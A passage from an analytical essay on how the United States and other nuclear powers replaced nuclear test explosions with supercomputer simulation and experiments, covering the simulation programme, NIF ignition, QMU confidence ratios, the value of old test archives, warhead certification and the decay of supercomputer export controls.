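Some of these machines were less useful than their speeds suggest, particularly early on. Blue Pacific, which IBM built for Livermore in 1998, was contracted to reach about three teraflops. When IBM fell behind on the intended processors, the company and the laboratory used slower ones, split the machine into three parts and joined them with a link. Its nominal speed was 3.9 teraflops, but McCoy and his co-authors admit that the link was too slow for a weapons calculation to use all three parts at once. They add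 that the codes were not ready to use the whole machine either.

The codes took much longer to develop than the hardware. Purple met the 100-teraflop target in 2005, and the laboratories could then run an entry-level three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon. According to McCoy and colleagues, the laboratories did not routinely use three-dimensional codes in enough detail for design and assessment until some fifteen years later. Livermore first showed that it could run such simulations on Sierra in about 2019, and expected them to become standard practice on El Capitan in 2025. By then the laboratory had a machine 28,000 times faster than the 1995 target. Faster computers were clearly necessary, but the planners who set that target greatly underestimated how much else the laboratories would need.

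### Experiments that feed the codes

A code can make accurate predictions only if it correctly describes how materials behave, so the laboratories test that description with experiments. In one kind of experiment, scientists detonate chemical explosives around an assembly that contains no material capable of a nuclear explosion. Under such pressure solid metal flows like a liquid, so they call this a hydrodynamic test. A powerful X-ray machine photographs the inside of the assembly during the implosion, and scientists compare the picture with the code's prediction. NNSA's *25 Years of Accomplishments*, its history of the computing programme, describes one such machine at Livermore, the Flash X-Ray. Los Alamos has another, which takes pictures from two directions. Subcritical experiments in Nevada add data on plutonium itself.

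The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, which opened in 2009, is designed to reach the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, which none of these experiments does. It aims 192 laser beams at a small metal cylinder, whose walls give off X-rays that compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until some of it fuses. According to *Weapons Activities*, the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027, matter in this extreme state generates most of a nuclear weapon's energy. Scientists can therefore use NIF to check parts of their codes that they could otherwise compare only with old tests.

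NIF's managers aimed for ignition by 2012. In laser fusion, ignition usually means that the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. Their simulations had predicted success, but the experiments fell far short. NIF first achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when lasers delivering 2.05 megajoules produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The yield rose to 3.88 megajoules in July 2023, 5.2 in February 2024 and 8.6 in April 2025, when it was about four times the energy delivered. The ten-year delay shows how wrong a detailed simulation can be when nobody can yet check it against a successful experiment.

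An energy release of 8.6 megajoules is equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT. That is slightly more than the nuclear energy release, equivalent to 1.8 kilograms, that the United States tried in 1994 to keep legal for hydronuclear experiments. The United States reads the treaty as banning those experiments but not laser fusion, which it does not regard as a nuclear explosion. This exemption has become more valuable because laser fusion experiments now release far more energy than they did in 1995.

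### France, China and Russia

France had the most explicit national plan outside the United States. After its last test, in January 1996, its atomic energy commission, the CEA, began a programme called Simulation, with the same three parts as the American one. The CEA bought a series of supercomputers and built two facilities: Epure, an X-ray facility in Burgundy, and the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, a counterpart to NIF that began experiments in 2014. Britain shares Epure under a 2010 treaty, so neither country has to pay for a full facility of its own.

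French designers used their final tests to prove a robust type of design, so that later warheads could stay close to a tested one. The warhead for France's air-launched missile, in service since 2009, was the first that the CEA guaranteed by simulation. France also dismantled its Pacific test site, giving up the readiness to resume testing that Clinton's third safeguard requires the United States to maintain.

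China and Russia publish much less. In about 2015, China's weapons laboratories at Mianyang completed Shenguang-III, a large laser with roughly a tenth of NIF's energy. Satellite images made public in early 2025 show a much bigger facility under construction there, apparently for laser fusion. Outside analysts estimated that its central hall was about 50% larger than NIF's. Russia is slowly building a laser at Sarov, its main weapons laboratory, with a planned energy above NIF's. Both countries also have supercomputers at their weapons laboratories, but neither discloses how well its codes work.

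All of these states had tested nuclear weapons before they turned to simulation, and all could afford large laboratories, so very few countries could use this substitute. Simulation was probably a less complete substitute for China, which had far less test data than the United States.

### AI at the laboratories

The laboratories have begun to use AI to learn more from both the codes and the experiments. In one method, scientists train a neural network on many simulations so that it can estimate in moments what a full code would take hours or days to calculate, then run the full code only on the most promising cases. Before NIF's December 2022 shot, a Livermore team used such a model, also trained on earlier experiments, to estimate a 74% chance of ignition.

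The weapons laboratories later began using language models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three laboratories. In July 2025 Livermore gave its whole staff, about 10,000 people, access to Anthropic's Claude. That November President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data in a shared AI platform under the Genesis Mission.

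Little money is earmarked for AI so far. The 2025 tax law gave NNSA an extra $3.9 billion for weapons work, of which $115 million, or 3%, was "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". AI can save a great deal of computing and staff time, but a network trained on simulations reproduces their errors. Unless AI also helps scientists design more informative experiments, it does more to speed up the substitute for nuclear tests than to make it more complete.

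### What the substitute cost

ASCI spent more than $5.2 billion in its first ten years, or close to $10 billion at 2026 prices. Over 80% of this paid for people developing the technology.

The cost of the whole weapons programme also stayed high. Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* gives an average of $3.64 billion a year for designing, testing and building weapons during the Cold War. For 1999–2008 the Department of Energy planned to spend $4.5 billion a year, before adjustment for inflation, on looking after them without tests. If the Cold War figure is in 1996 dollars, as was usual in the project that produced it, the planned spending comes to about $3.8 billion a year in the same dollars, slightly more than the Cold War average.

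Spending has since grown far beyond that level. For fiscal year 2027, NNSA requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities, 35% more than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). This is about $13 billion in 1996 dollars, although the spending categories do not match exactly. Nearly half of the increase would go to modernising the factories that make weapon materials and components. Funding for simulation, experiments and related engineering would rise from $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion, about a sixth of the request.

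Congress had not settled the request by July 2026. At that point, a House committee's bill would have given NNSA as a whole $5.7 billion less than it requested, while a Senate committee's bill would authorise extra money to raise NIF's fusion yield. The request had no line for explosive testing, as the trade publication ExchangeMonitor noted in *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

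Computing takes a falling share of Livermore's budget for research, technology and engineering. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists $297 million for simulation and computing at the laboratory in 2025, $238 million in 2026 and a requested $233 million in 2027. Over the same period, the total for research, technology and engineering rises from $1.17 billion to $1.36 billion. The fall in computing follows the arrival of the El Capitan supercomputer, so it may reflect the end of a large purchase more than a loss of interest in simulation.

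These figures are public because the US government never hid the substitution. Clinton announced it in the same statement as the zero-yield decision, Congress funded it every year, and the laboratories advertised the speed of each new machine. In the 1990s the Western States Legal Foundation, a Californian campaign group opposed to the work, argued that the United States and other nuclear powers meant their laboratory programmes "to mitigate or overcome" the limits of a test ban. Other governments could see the buildings and the budgets, but the codes and their results were secret, so they had to guess how good the substitute was.

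### How much of this did the ban cause?

Weapons computing grew after 1992, but so did computing almost everywhere, so the growth does not prove that the test ban caused it. Some of the work had begun before the ban. A Sandia team won a prize for parallel computing in 1987, and Livermore started a three-year project on it in 1989. In 1991 Frank Bobrowicz of Los Alamos proposed that realistic "numerical experiments" become a guiding method for the weapons laboratories. Even the Red supercomputer was already on order when ASCI began.

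Much of the case for the ban's influence comes from people with a stake in ASCI. Larzelere helped to lead it early on, and McCoy and his co-authors ran its successor at Livermore. Their main argument is that ordinary progress would have been too slow. *Science & Technology Review* interpreted Moore's law as a doubling of computer power about every two years. At that rate, Livermore's 13.7 billion operations a second would have grown 32-fold in a decade, to 0.44 teraflops, and Purple was more than 200 times faster.

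This comparison exaggerates the effect of the ban. Moore's law describes progress in chips, and ASCI gained much of its extra speed by buying many more of them, which any rich enough customer could have done. Japan's Earth Simulator, built for climate and earth science, ran at about 36 teraflops on the standard benchmark in 2002, five times faster than White. A computer of roughly the size ASCI wanted therefore did not require a test ban. Oak Ridge, a US laboratory for open science, passed 100 teraflops with its Jaguar machine in 2007, two years after Purple. Jaguar is weaker evidence, however, because its design descended from Red Storm, a computer Sandia had developed for the weapons programme.

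Without the ban, the hardware would probably still have become available within a few years of 2005, but the laboratories might not have bought it or learned to use it so soon. Their computing budgets were falling before Reis arrived, and designers who could still test would have had less reason to spend decades developing three-dimensional codes that nobody outside the weapons programme would write for them. The ban probably had its largest effect on these codes and the supporting experiments.

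Computing advances that would have happened anyway also helped to replace tests, so they count towards the displacement rate. Cheap processors from the personal computer market weakened the test ban, although their makers had no interest in nuclear weapons. A government can refuse to fund a programme like ASCI, but it has much less control over commercially funded progress.

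## How well did simulation replace tests, and why did it need data from earlier explosions?

Designers can no longer check a weapons code's calculations with a new nuclear test, so they trust the code mainly because it can reproduce the results of explosions from before 1992. Simulation therefore still depends on those earlier tests. This affects which weapons it can support and which countries can use it.

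### Fitting a code to old tests

A weapons code begins with equations for physical processes, such as the flow of metal under extreme pressure, and with measured properties of the materials. Where scientists do not understand a process well enough to calculate it, they put in an adjustable number, called a knob, and set it to the value that best matches past tests. In 2008 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed how the laboratories assess weapons without testing them. One chapter of that review, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, counts four such knobs and calls them the largest gap in scientists' understanding of a nuclear explosion.

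Before they trust a code, scientists look for programming mistakes and check that it solves its equations accurately. To test whether the equations themselves are right, they compare the results with experiments. In 2008 laboratory experiments covered only a small part of the conditions in a nuclear explosion, according to the National Academies' *Overview* of the same review. For the rest, the laboratories relied on archived data from earlier nuclear tests.

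This archive covers more than 1,000 US explosions, over 800 of them underground. The National Academies (2009) looked at how the laboratories use it. Much of it consisted of film, paper records and oscilloscope traces, which staff had spent decades scanning. To check a code against an old test, scientists use the code to calculate the signal an instrument should have recorded, then compare it with the original trace. They have found mistakes in the records this way. In 2009 Los Alamos and Livermore were still trying to work out why they inferred different yields from the same kind of radioactive debris.

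The archive also has gaps. In 2009, some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data had never left individual scientists' safes. Records of the early tests are the least complete, although those tests are more likely to include failures, which help show where a design stops working. Later tests provide less information about how far a working weapon was from failing, because the laboratories rarely tested one close to the conditions in which it would fail.

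### Why confidence falls away from tested designs

A fitted model can be accurate near the data used to fit it and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose an engineer who knows nothing about the physics of braking measures a car's braking distance as 4.5 metres from 30 km/h and 12.5 metres from 50 km/h, then draws a straight line through the two points. The line predicts 8.5 metres from 40 km/h, close to the actual 8, but only 32.5 metres from 100 km/h, when the actual distance is 50. Braking distance rises with the square of the speed, which the engineer could not have learned from two measurements.

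An engineer who knew that law could have predicted all four distances from a single measurement. Understanding the physics better reduces the need for data in the same way. JASON, the group of scientists that had advised against low-yield tests in 1995, wrote in *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) that greater understanding would let the laboratories rely less on calibrating their weapons codes and more on prediction.

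Weapons codes contain far more physics than a straight line, but they have a similar weakness. The National Academies found no clear way to estimate how wrong a code would be about an experiment that nobody had yet done. There was also no agreed way to measure how similar a new problem was to an old one, so designers had to judge this from experience.

If the code leaves out an important process, running it more often does not solve the problem. The laboratories estimate much of their uncertainty by repeating a calculation many times with slightly different inputs and measuring how much the results vary. Every run would omit the same process, so the results could agree closely and all be wrong.

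### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began to use a common method, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), to express how confident they were in a weapon. By 2006 it was NNSA's principal method for assessing weapons, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Scientists list the steps that have to succeed for the weapon to work. For each step they choose a quantity they can measure or calculate, and estimate the minimum value it must reach. The margin, M, is the gap between the expected value and that minimum. The uncertainty, U, is how far the two estimates might be wrong. Dividing one by the other gives the confidence ratio:

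confidence ratio = M / U

*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, an earlier JASON review by Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), explains the idea with a petrol engine. If the spark is too weak, the fuel does not ignite, but once the spark is strong enough, making it stronger has almost no effect. The figures below are invented and give spark energy in millijoules.

| Engine | Spark delivered | Spark needed | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
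|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 50 ± 6 | 20 ± 4 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| After years in storage | 44 ± 8 | 20 ± 4 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Redesigned but not tested | 70 ± 17 | 20 ± 8 | 50 | 25 | 2 |

For the tested engine, the margin is 50 − 20 = 30 and the uncertainty is 6 + 4 = 10, so the ratio is 3. Storage weakens the spark and makes its strength less certain, which lowers the ratio to 2. The redesigned engine has by far the largest margin, but its ratio is no better than the stored engine's, because nobody has run it and the engineers are less sure of both numbers. Eardley and colleagues warn that in weapons, too, a change meant to increase a margin can also add uncertainty.

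The ratio depends heavily on the definitions of its parts. Adding the two uncertainties is the cautious choice. If the errors are independent, scientists often take the square root of the sum of their squares instead, which here gives about 7.2 and raises the first ratio from 3 to 4.2. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting the uncertainty, which would lower the first ratio from 3 to 2. In 2008 the laboratories had not agreed whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two, a choice that can double or halve the result.

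A ratio also does not show what kind of uncertainty it reflects. The National Academies describe two imaginary groups of devices. In the first, manufacturing is uneven, and 90% of the devices will work. In the second, the devices are practically identical, and scientists are 90% sure that all of them will work. Using two devices from the first group raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. Using more devices from the second group leaves the chance at 90%, because they will either all work or all fail.

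### What the reviewers thought of the method

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. They found that managers and scientists disagreed about what QMU was, and that some senior designers feared it would lead younger colleagues to trust simulations more than test data. Three years later the National Academies judged QMU a sound and valuable framework, but found that the laboratories had not identified all the steps at which a weapon could fail. They also concluded that formulas could not replace the judgement of experienced designers.

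The laboratories were still at an early stage in applying quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). For their 2007 assessment of the stockpile, they explicitly calculated margins and uncertainties for only one measure of each warhead's performance, according to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*. Someone from Sandia told the reviewers that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". At Los Alamos, however, the method had already led to two changes expected to increase one warhead's margin and helped staff close a nine-year-old investigation.

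These reviews give good support for using QMU to decide which problems deserve attention and to follow a weapon as it ages. They give much less support for treating a ratio as the probability that a weapon will work, because scientists would need to know how likely extreme errors are, and there are too few comparable tests to estimate that. Eardley and colleagues thought that even resuming tests would not provide enough.

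### Maintaining old weapons

Simulation and experiments have replaced tests most completely in maintaining existing weapons. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without explosions if it paid for the work and focused it properly. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the technical means for this were better than the 2002 committee had expected. Computers had improved, new experimental facilities had opened, and studies had put the minimum life of the weapons' plutonium cores at 85 to 100 years.

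Part of the explanation is that the United States had never relied much on nuclear tests to check its stockpile. A modern US weapon has about 6,000 components, and a test ban restricts testing only of those in the nuclear part. In the last decade of testing, the United States exploded about one weapon from the stockpile each year, nearly always a newly made one, to check that production had gone well. It never regularly exploded old weapons to see whether they still worked. Instead, technicians took samples apart and inspected them, and they still do.

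The success of maintenance is therefore weaker evidence for simulation than it seems, because maintenance had relied little on nuclear tests before the ban. Simulation did help technicians judge whether a defect mattered, and this became more important as the weapons aged beyond earlier experience. The 2002 committee thought closer inspection would have been needed even without a ban.

Every year since 1996, the directors of the three laboratories have had to state whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether the country needs to test. The head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, gives a separate opinion with help from retired weapons designers and others. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that both the directors and the commander then saw no need for a test. This is useful evidence, but most of the people qualified to make the judgement work or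 used to work for the laboratories they are judging.

Supporters of testing argue that confidence in the warheads will still erode. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) describes the view that repeated refurbishment weakens the link between today's warheads and the designs that passed a test, so that only new tests can maintain confidence. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites members of a 2009 commission on nuclear strategy who opposed the treaty and thought that even the best scientific programme would probably need tests over time to be fully validated. The Congressional Research Service also records a narrower argument from Condoleezza Rice, who said in 2007, as secretary of state, that the United States might one day find a fault in a critical warhead that it could not diagnose or repair without a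 test.

JASON looked for such erosion in 2009 and found no evidence that accumulated changes had made it riskier to certify the deployed warheads. It expected that refurbishment like that already under way could extend their lives for decades without loss of confidence. The 2002 committee had also pointed out that there were always too few tests to measure reliability statistically, so a return to testing would not make this possible.

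The argument about statistics addresses only part of the worry, because a few tests could reveal a good deal about a fault shared by every weapon of a type, even though they reveal little about defects that vary from one weapon to the next. If scientists were 90% sure that a refurbished design worked, and all copies were practically identical, a single successful explosion would remove most of the doubt. This is the best technical case for testing, but it supports only an occasional test of a particular suspect design, as Rice suggested, and not a regular programme.

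Expert judgment is another source of error. Eardley and colleagues estimated from conversations with laboratory staff that about 24 of nearly 1,200 US tests, or 2%, had surprised the people who planned them. They had not gone through the records, and they thought the figure was probably too high for today's weapons, which designers have studied more carefully than earlier ones. They also considered a 2% risk acceptable because the systems that control and deliver the weapons are more likely to fail.

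There is stronger evidence that skills and facilities can erode. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a material in one of its submarine warheads, and then needed substantial effort to requalify the production process, finishing in 2008. Funding for inspecting the stockpile fell from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, when JASON warned that the inspection programme was becoming inadequate. Siegfried Hecker, the former director of Los Alamos, disagreed with the reassuring estimate for plutonium and returned to the laboratory as a volunteer to study how plutonium ages, according to Betz in *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*. Test explosions would not restore a lost production process or pay for inspections, so most of these problems would exist even without a test ban.

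### Certifying new ones

Simulation has replaced tests much less fully in developing new weapons. The 2002 committee accepted that a test ban would prevent the United States from certifying new designs with as much confidence as it had in its existing ones, and it thought no untested design should enter the stockpile. It thought the United States could still put an already tested nuclear component into a new missile or bomb, as long as the changes around it stayed within limits that earlier tests supported.

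NNSA wanted the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) to be a new design that was easier to make and maintain and needed no explosive test. The military relaxed its demands on size and weight so that designers could leave larger margins. In March 2007, NNSA chose Livermore's design over Los Alamos's. Hafemeister, in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough*, calls Livermore's the more cautious design and notes that it had been tested before, unlike Los Alamos's more creative one. Without new explosive tests to compare the designs, similarity to one already tested was an advantage in itself.

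Even this design faced doubts about whether it could be certified without a test. JASON reviewed the certification plan that year and decided that it needed more work. Lewis (2007), in *JASON Questions RRW*, cites JASON's call for new experiments, better codes and a quantitative measure of how the design related to past tests. He suspected that NNSA's plan could have produced a warhead that nobody could certify without an explosion. NNSA took the same review as support, and its press release, *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW*, emphasised that the warhead could be certified without a test if the laboratories did the additional work.

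The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded in 2008 that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a test if it was "close" to designs in the archive and they improved their methods. The safest choice would be a design that lay between two successful tests, like the 40 km/h prediction in the braking example. Any change should also move the design away from failure, and the committee suggested a confidence ratio above about 3. But the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness, so experts had to judge whether a design was close enough.

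Nobody found out whether RRW would have met these conditions, because the warhead was never built. Congress refused to fund it for 2008, asking first for a new explanation of what the nuclear arsenal was for. RRW is therefore not an example of a design that the test ban stopped, and it does not prove that simulation could have replaced the test.

By 2012, according to the National Research Council, the government was seriously considering changes to the nuclear parts of warheads that the 2002 committee would have avoided as too risky. These included using parts from other tested weapons and new parts within the range of tested designs. The W93, a warhead now in development for US submarines, continues this approach. NNSA says that the warhead's main nuclear components will draw on designs already deployed or tested, and that it will need no explosive test. If it enters service on those terms,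 it will be good evidence that simulation can support new warheads similar to tested designs, but not that it can support an unfamiliar design.

Disarmament advocates think this is enough to defeat much of the purpose of a test ban. *Computer Simulations and the Need for Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Vargas, 2024) argues that faster computers, accumulated data and AI allow states to develop new weapons while complying with the CTBT, contrary to the treaty's goal. Civiak, writing for Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, objected that RRW would greatly expand work with plutonium, including making cores for newly designed weapons. The U.S. Code (2021) gives the critics some support, since it directs the stewardship programme to preserve the country's competence in weapons design as well as to keep the existing stockpile reliable.

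In 2009, Kristensen and Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists read JASON's findings as a clear rejection of the claim that warheads had to be replaced to stay reliable. If they were right, replacement is a choice to modernise and cannot be defended as a necessary consequence of giving up tests.

The critics are right that modernisation continued, but Vargas goes too far in inferring what laboratories can do from what the treaty permits. A government may legally simulate any weapon, but its designers can trust the result only if the weapon resembles something they have tested. The displacement rate was probably high for modest changes to proven designs and low for designs that don't closely resemble any in the archive.

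The number of unfamiliar designs the ban prevented is harder to estimate. The 2002 committee reported that weapons technology had reached a plateau by the early 1980s, as the designs that interested the military approached physical limits. The armed forces had also shown little lasting interest in the more exotic concepts tested in the 1960s and 1970s, none of which remained in the stockpile. After the Cold War, they had no requirement for a new design that needed a test. Further tests were worth less to the United States by the time the ban came, which made it easier to accept and probably reduced its effect. A lasting ban that began in 1958 would have stopped much more.

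### The advantage of a large archive

Because the codes need old test data, a ban on new tests affects countries very differently. The United States and Russia have by far the largest archives. China's is less than a twentieth the size of the American one, and North Korea has tested only six times. A country that has never tested can write a code and measure the properties of materials, but it has no data from its own explosions to calibrate the code.

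The number of tests is only a rough guide to an archive's value. Little of the US record bears directly on any one warhead, and the 2002 committee considered the most recent 25 years of data the most relevant. A country may also have access to an ally's experience. Britain conducted 24 tests, more than half its total, jointly with the United States.

A newcomer can also build a crude bomb without an archive of test data. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing the design. The National Academies note that designers in 1945, with no test data, predicted yields to within a factor of two, though that would be far too inaccurate today. An archive matters most for compact, efficient weapons with small margins. A test ban therefore does more to keep a newcomer from advanced weapons than from a first crude one. States that already had advanced weapons when they stopped testing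 can maintain them and make modest improvements. Marín Bosch complained of this inequality during the treaty talks. Simulation has deepened it, because faster computers are more useful to a country with more test data to check their results against.

### Would new tests help rivals catch up?

Nuclear specialists now use the same inequality to argue against a return to US testing. After President Trump called for tests in October 2025, they told Losey (2025) of Defense News that full explosions would be unnecessary and costly. They also expected other countries to follow with tests of their own, which would give those countries a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Victor Reis reasoned similarly when he proposed the stewardship programme. According to Betz, he thought that after about 1,000 explosions, a few more would reveal little about existing weapons.

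If the United States and China each carried out ten more tests, the US archive of test data would grow by about 1% and China's, which now covers 45 tests, by 22%. China could use the new data to correct its simulation codes and then apply them to a wider range of designs.

The calculation probably understates what the United States would learn. Eardley and colleagues point out that many old tests recorded little beyond overall results such as yield, so a few explosions with modern instruments could fill gaps in the data. The United States would learn most about unfamiliar designs, because the existing archive is least useful for them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended testing by saying that a country should know what it has and make sure it works. The reviews of 2002, 2009 and 2012 indicate that the United States can largely do this for the existing stockpile without new tests.

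The argument also assumes that rivals won't test if the United States doesn't. If China is already secretly conducting low-yield tests, as the Trump administration alleges, American restraint protects less of the US lead. But China would still learn far more from open, full-scale tests than from explosions small enough to hide.

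## Could the substitute itself be denied, through export controls on supercomputers?

While the United States was building supercomputers to replace its own nuclear tests, it was trying to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons laboratories. If it had succeeded, a test ban would have limited its rivals more than it limited the United States, because they would have given up test explosions without getting the substitute.

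Export controls on supercomputers are older than the test ban. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee in which any member could block another's sale of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries as well. In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that the policy had worked very well during the Cold War. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had covertly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member decides on its own exports.

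### Control levels and ordinary machines

At first the United States and Japan kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its specifications, so the figure reflected the hardware's theoretical speed rather than its speed on real programs. One MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations a second. The first threshold was 195 MTOPS, slightly above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s.

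From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others could buy almost nothing. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel were in the third tier, where computers above a certain speed needed a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces how these rules changed. The table gives the main steps for countries such as Russia and China.

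| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware at about that time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded 195 by early 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Widely sold multiprocessor machines: 4,000–5,000 in 1995 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers; 7,000 for civilians | The same class of machine: 7,500 forecast for late 1996 or 1997 |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers; 12,300 for civilians | 70 ordinary processors linked together: about 38,000 in 1998 |
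| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000–4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Computers linked from ready-made parts: up to 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One new Intel server chip: 6,500; a popular server with 32 of them: 190,000 |

By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

### Why a fixed limit decays

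The limit rose about 970-fold in less than eleven years, doubling roughly every 13 months. Chips that doubled in power every two years would have become only about 40 times faster in that time. Manufacturers were also putting many more chips into each machine, and the government was loosening its policy.

A fixed limit actually becomes stricter on paper, because more and more ordinary machines exceed it. What decays is the government's ability to enforce it. Officials can keep track of a few dozen supercomputers that need regular visits from the manufacturer, but not of thousands of small machines that dealers sell around the world. The time before ordinary hardware reaches a limit is:

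years = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ current speed)

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chips ran at about 3,500 MTOPS, one-eighth of the 28,000 limit. If chip speed had doubled every two years, a single chip would have taken six years to reach the limit. But a buyer could have reached it immediately, at least on paper, by linking eight of these chips.

Clustering links separate computers so that they work on one problem. In April 1998 Los Alamos spent four days and $150,000 building the 70-processor cluster in the table. It was five times faster than any single machine that a Russian or Chinese buyer could then import without a licence. Since the limit applied to each machine separately, it did not stop anyone from buying the parts of such a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) therefore called the control system "ineffective". It cited a Livermore analysis which found that ignoring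 clusters created "a false sense of security". It also included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India.

A cluster was usually less useful than its MTOPS rating suggested. Los Alamos officials told GAO that building one was easier than running it, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The processors also lost time waiting for data from one another, which slowed work on some problems much more than others. Experts the government consulted in 1997 thought a hostile state would need several years to write the software for a large cluster, and that the best computers would be about ten times faster by then.

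Goodman and colleagues proposed that a limit is useful only if it lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed below which governments cannot control sales, and the upper bound is the lowest speed above it at which a computer makes some important military task possible. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of military research tasks starting at about 7,000 and a group of battlefield tasks at about 10,000. They expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before 2000, after which the controls could no longer block either group. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. They had difficulty finding tasks that were extremely important, within a rival's abilities and impossible on uncontrolled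 machines.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete. By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to end the controls, but he kept them because a 1997 law required them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a new measure, adjusted peak performance, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A better measure can rank machines more accurately, but ordinary hardware will still exceed any fixed threshold.

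### India builds its own

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray supercomputer, mainly to forecast the weather. US officials feared it would also help Indian nuclear and missile programmes. They refused to sell the model India wanted, but in 1987 agreed to sell a slower one under strict conditions. India bought it, but in 1988 also set up a national centre, C-DAC, to build its own supercomputers. C-DAC completed the first of its PARAM machines in 1991, using many inexpensive British processors in parallel.

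The refusal led India to build supercomputers instead of buying them, but PARAM was a weak substitute, even though it became a standard example of an export control that backfired. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), US officials believed the PARAM series ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, though India had not let them test it. By then a civilian buyer in India could import a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The later PARAMs also used American processors, so India still depended on the United States for chips.

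India still needed test explosions even though it had its own supercomputers. After its tests in May 1998, the Indian government said that one purpose had been to collect data for better computer simulation of its designs.

### Russia gets what it had been refused

Russia wanted American computers to make up for the test ban. Its atomic energy ministry asked to buy a supercomputer from the American company Convex and discussed the request with US officials as part of wider talks on maintaining weapons under the treaty, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Russia later said that US negotiators had promised it access to such machines if it signed, but the Clinton administration denied this, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. If Russia's account is right, Russia, like the US military, made a substitute for testing a condition of accepting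 the ban.

The United States refused to supply supercomputers for nuclear weapons simulation, and in October 1996 the Commerce Department turned down applications from IBM and Convex. By then American machines had reached Russian weapons laboratories. On 30 September, GAO told Congress that Russia was unlikely to have acquired any computer above 3,500 MTOPS. That same month Silicon Graphics shipped four machines, with a combined speed of more than 4,400 MTOPS, to the laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond 1997) reports that the company had accepted a statement that the buyer would use them to model water pollution.

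IBM's Russian subsidiary made a larger sale that month, of 16 computers and switches to connect them, for about $1.5 million. It knew that the buyer, an intermediary, was acting for Arzamas-16, the laboratory at Sarov. In November one of the subsidiary's employees helped install the computers. In January 1997 the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced the purchases at a press conference and said that the machines would help Russia maintain its arsenal without tests.

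The sale was illegal because the seller knew that the buyer was a weapons laboratory. Speed alone would not have made it illegal, since the 16 machines could together reach about 10,000 MTOPS, an average of some 600 each, and none was close to the limit of 2,000. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum criminal fine, $8.5 million, according to the USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency.

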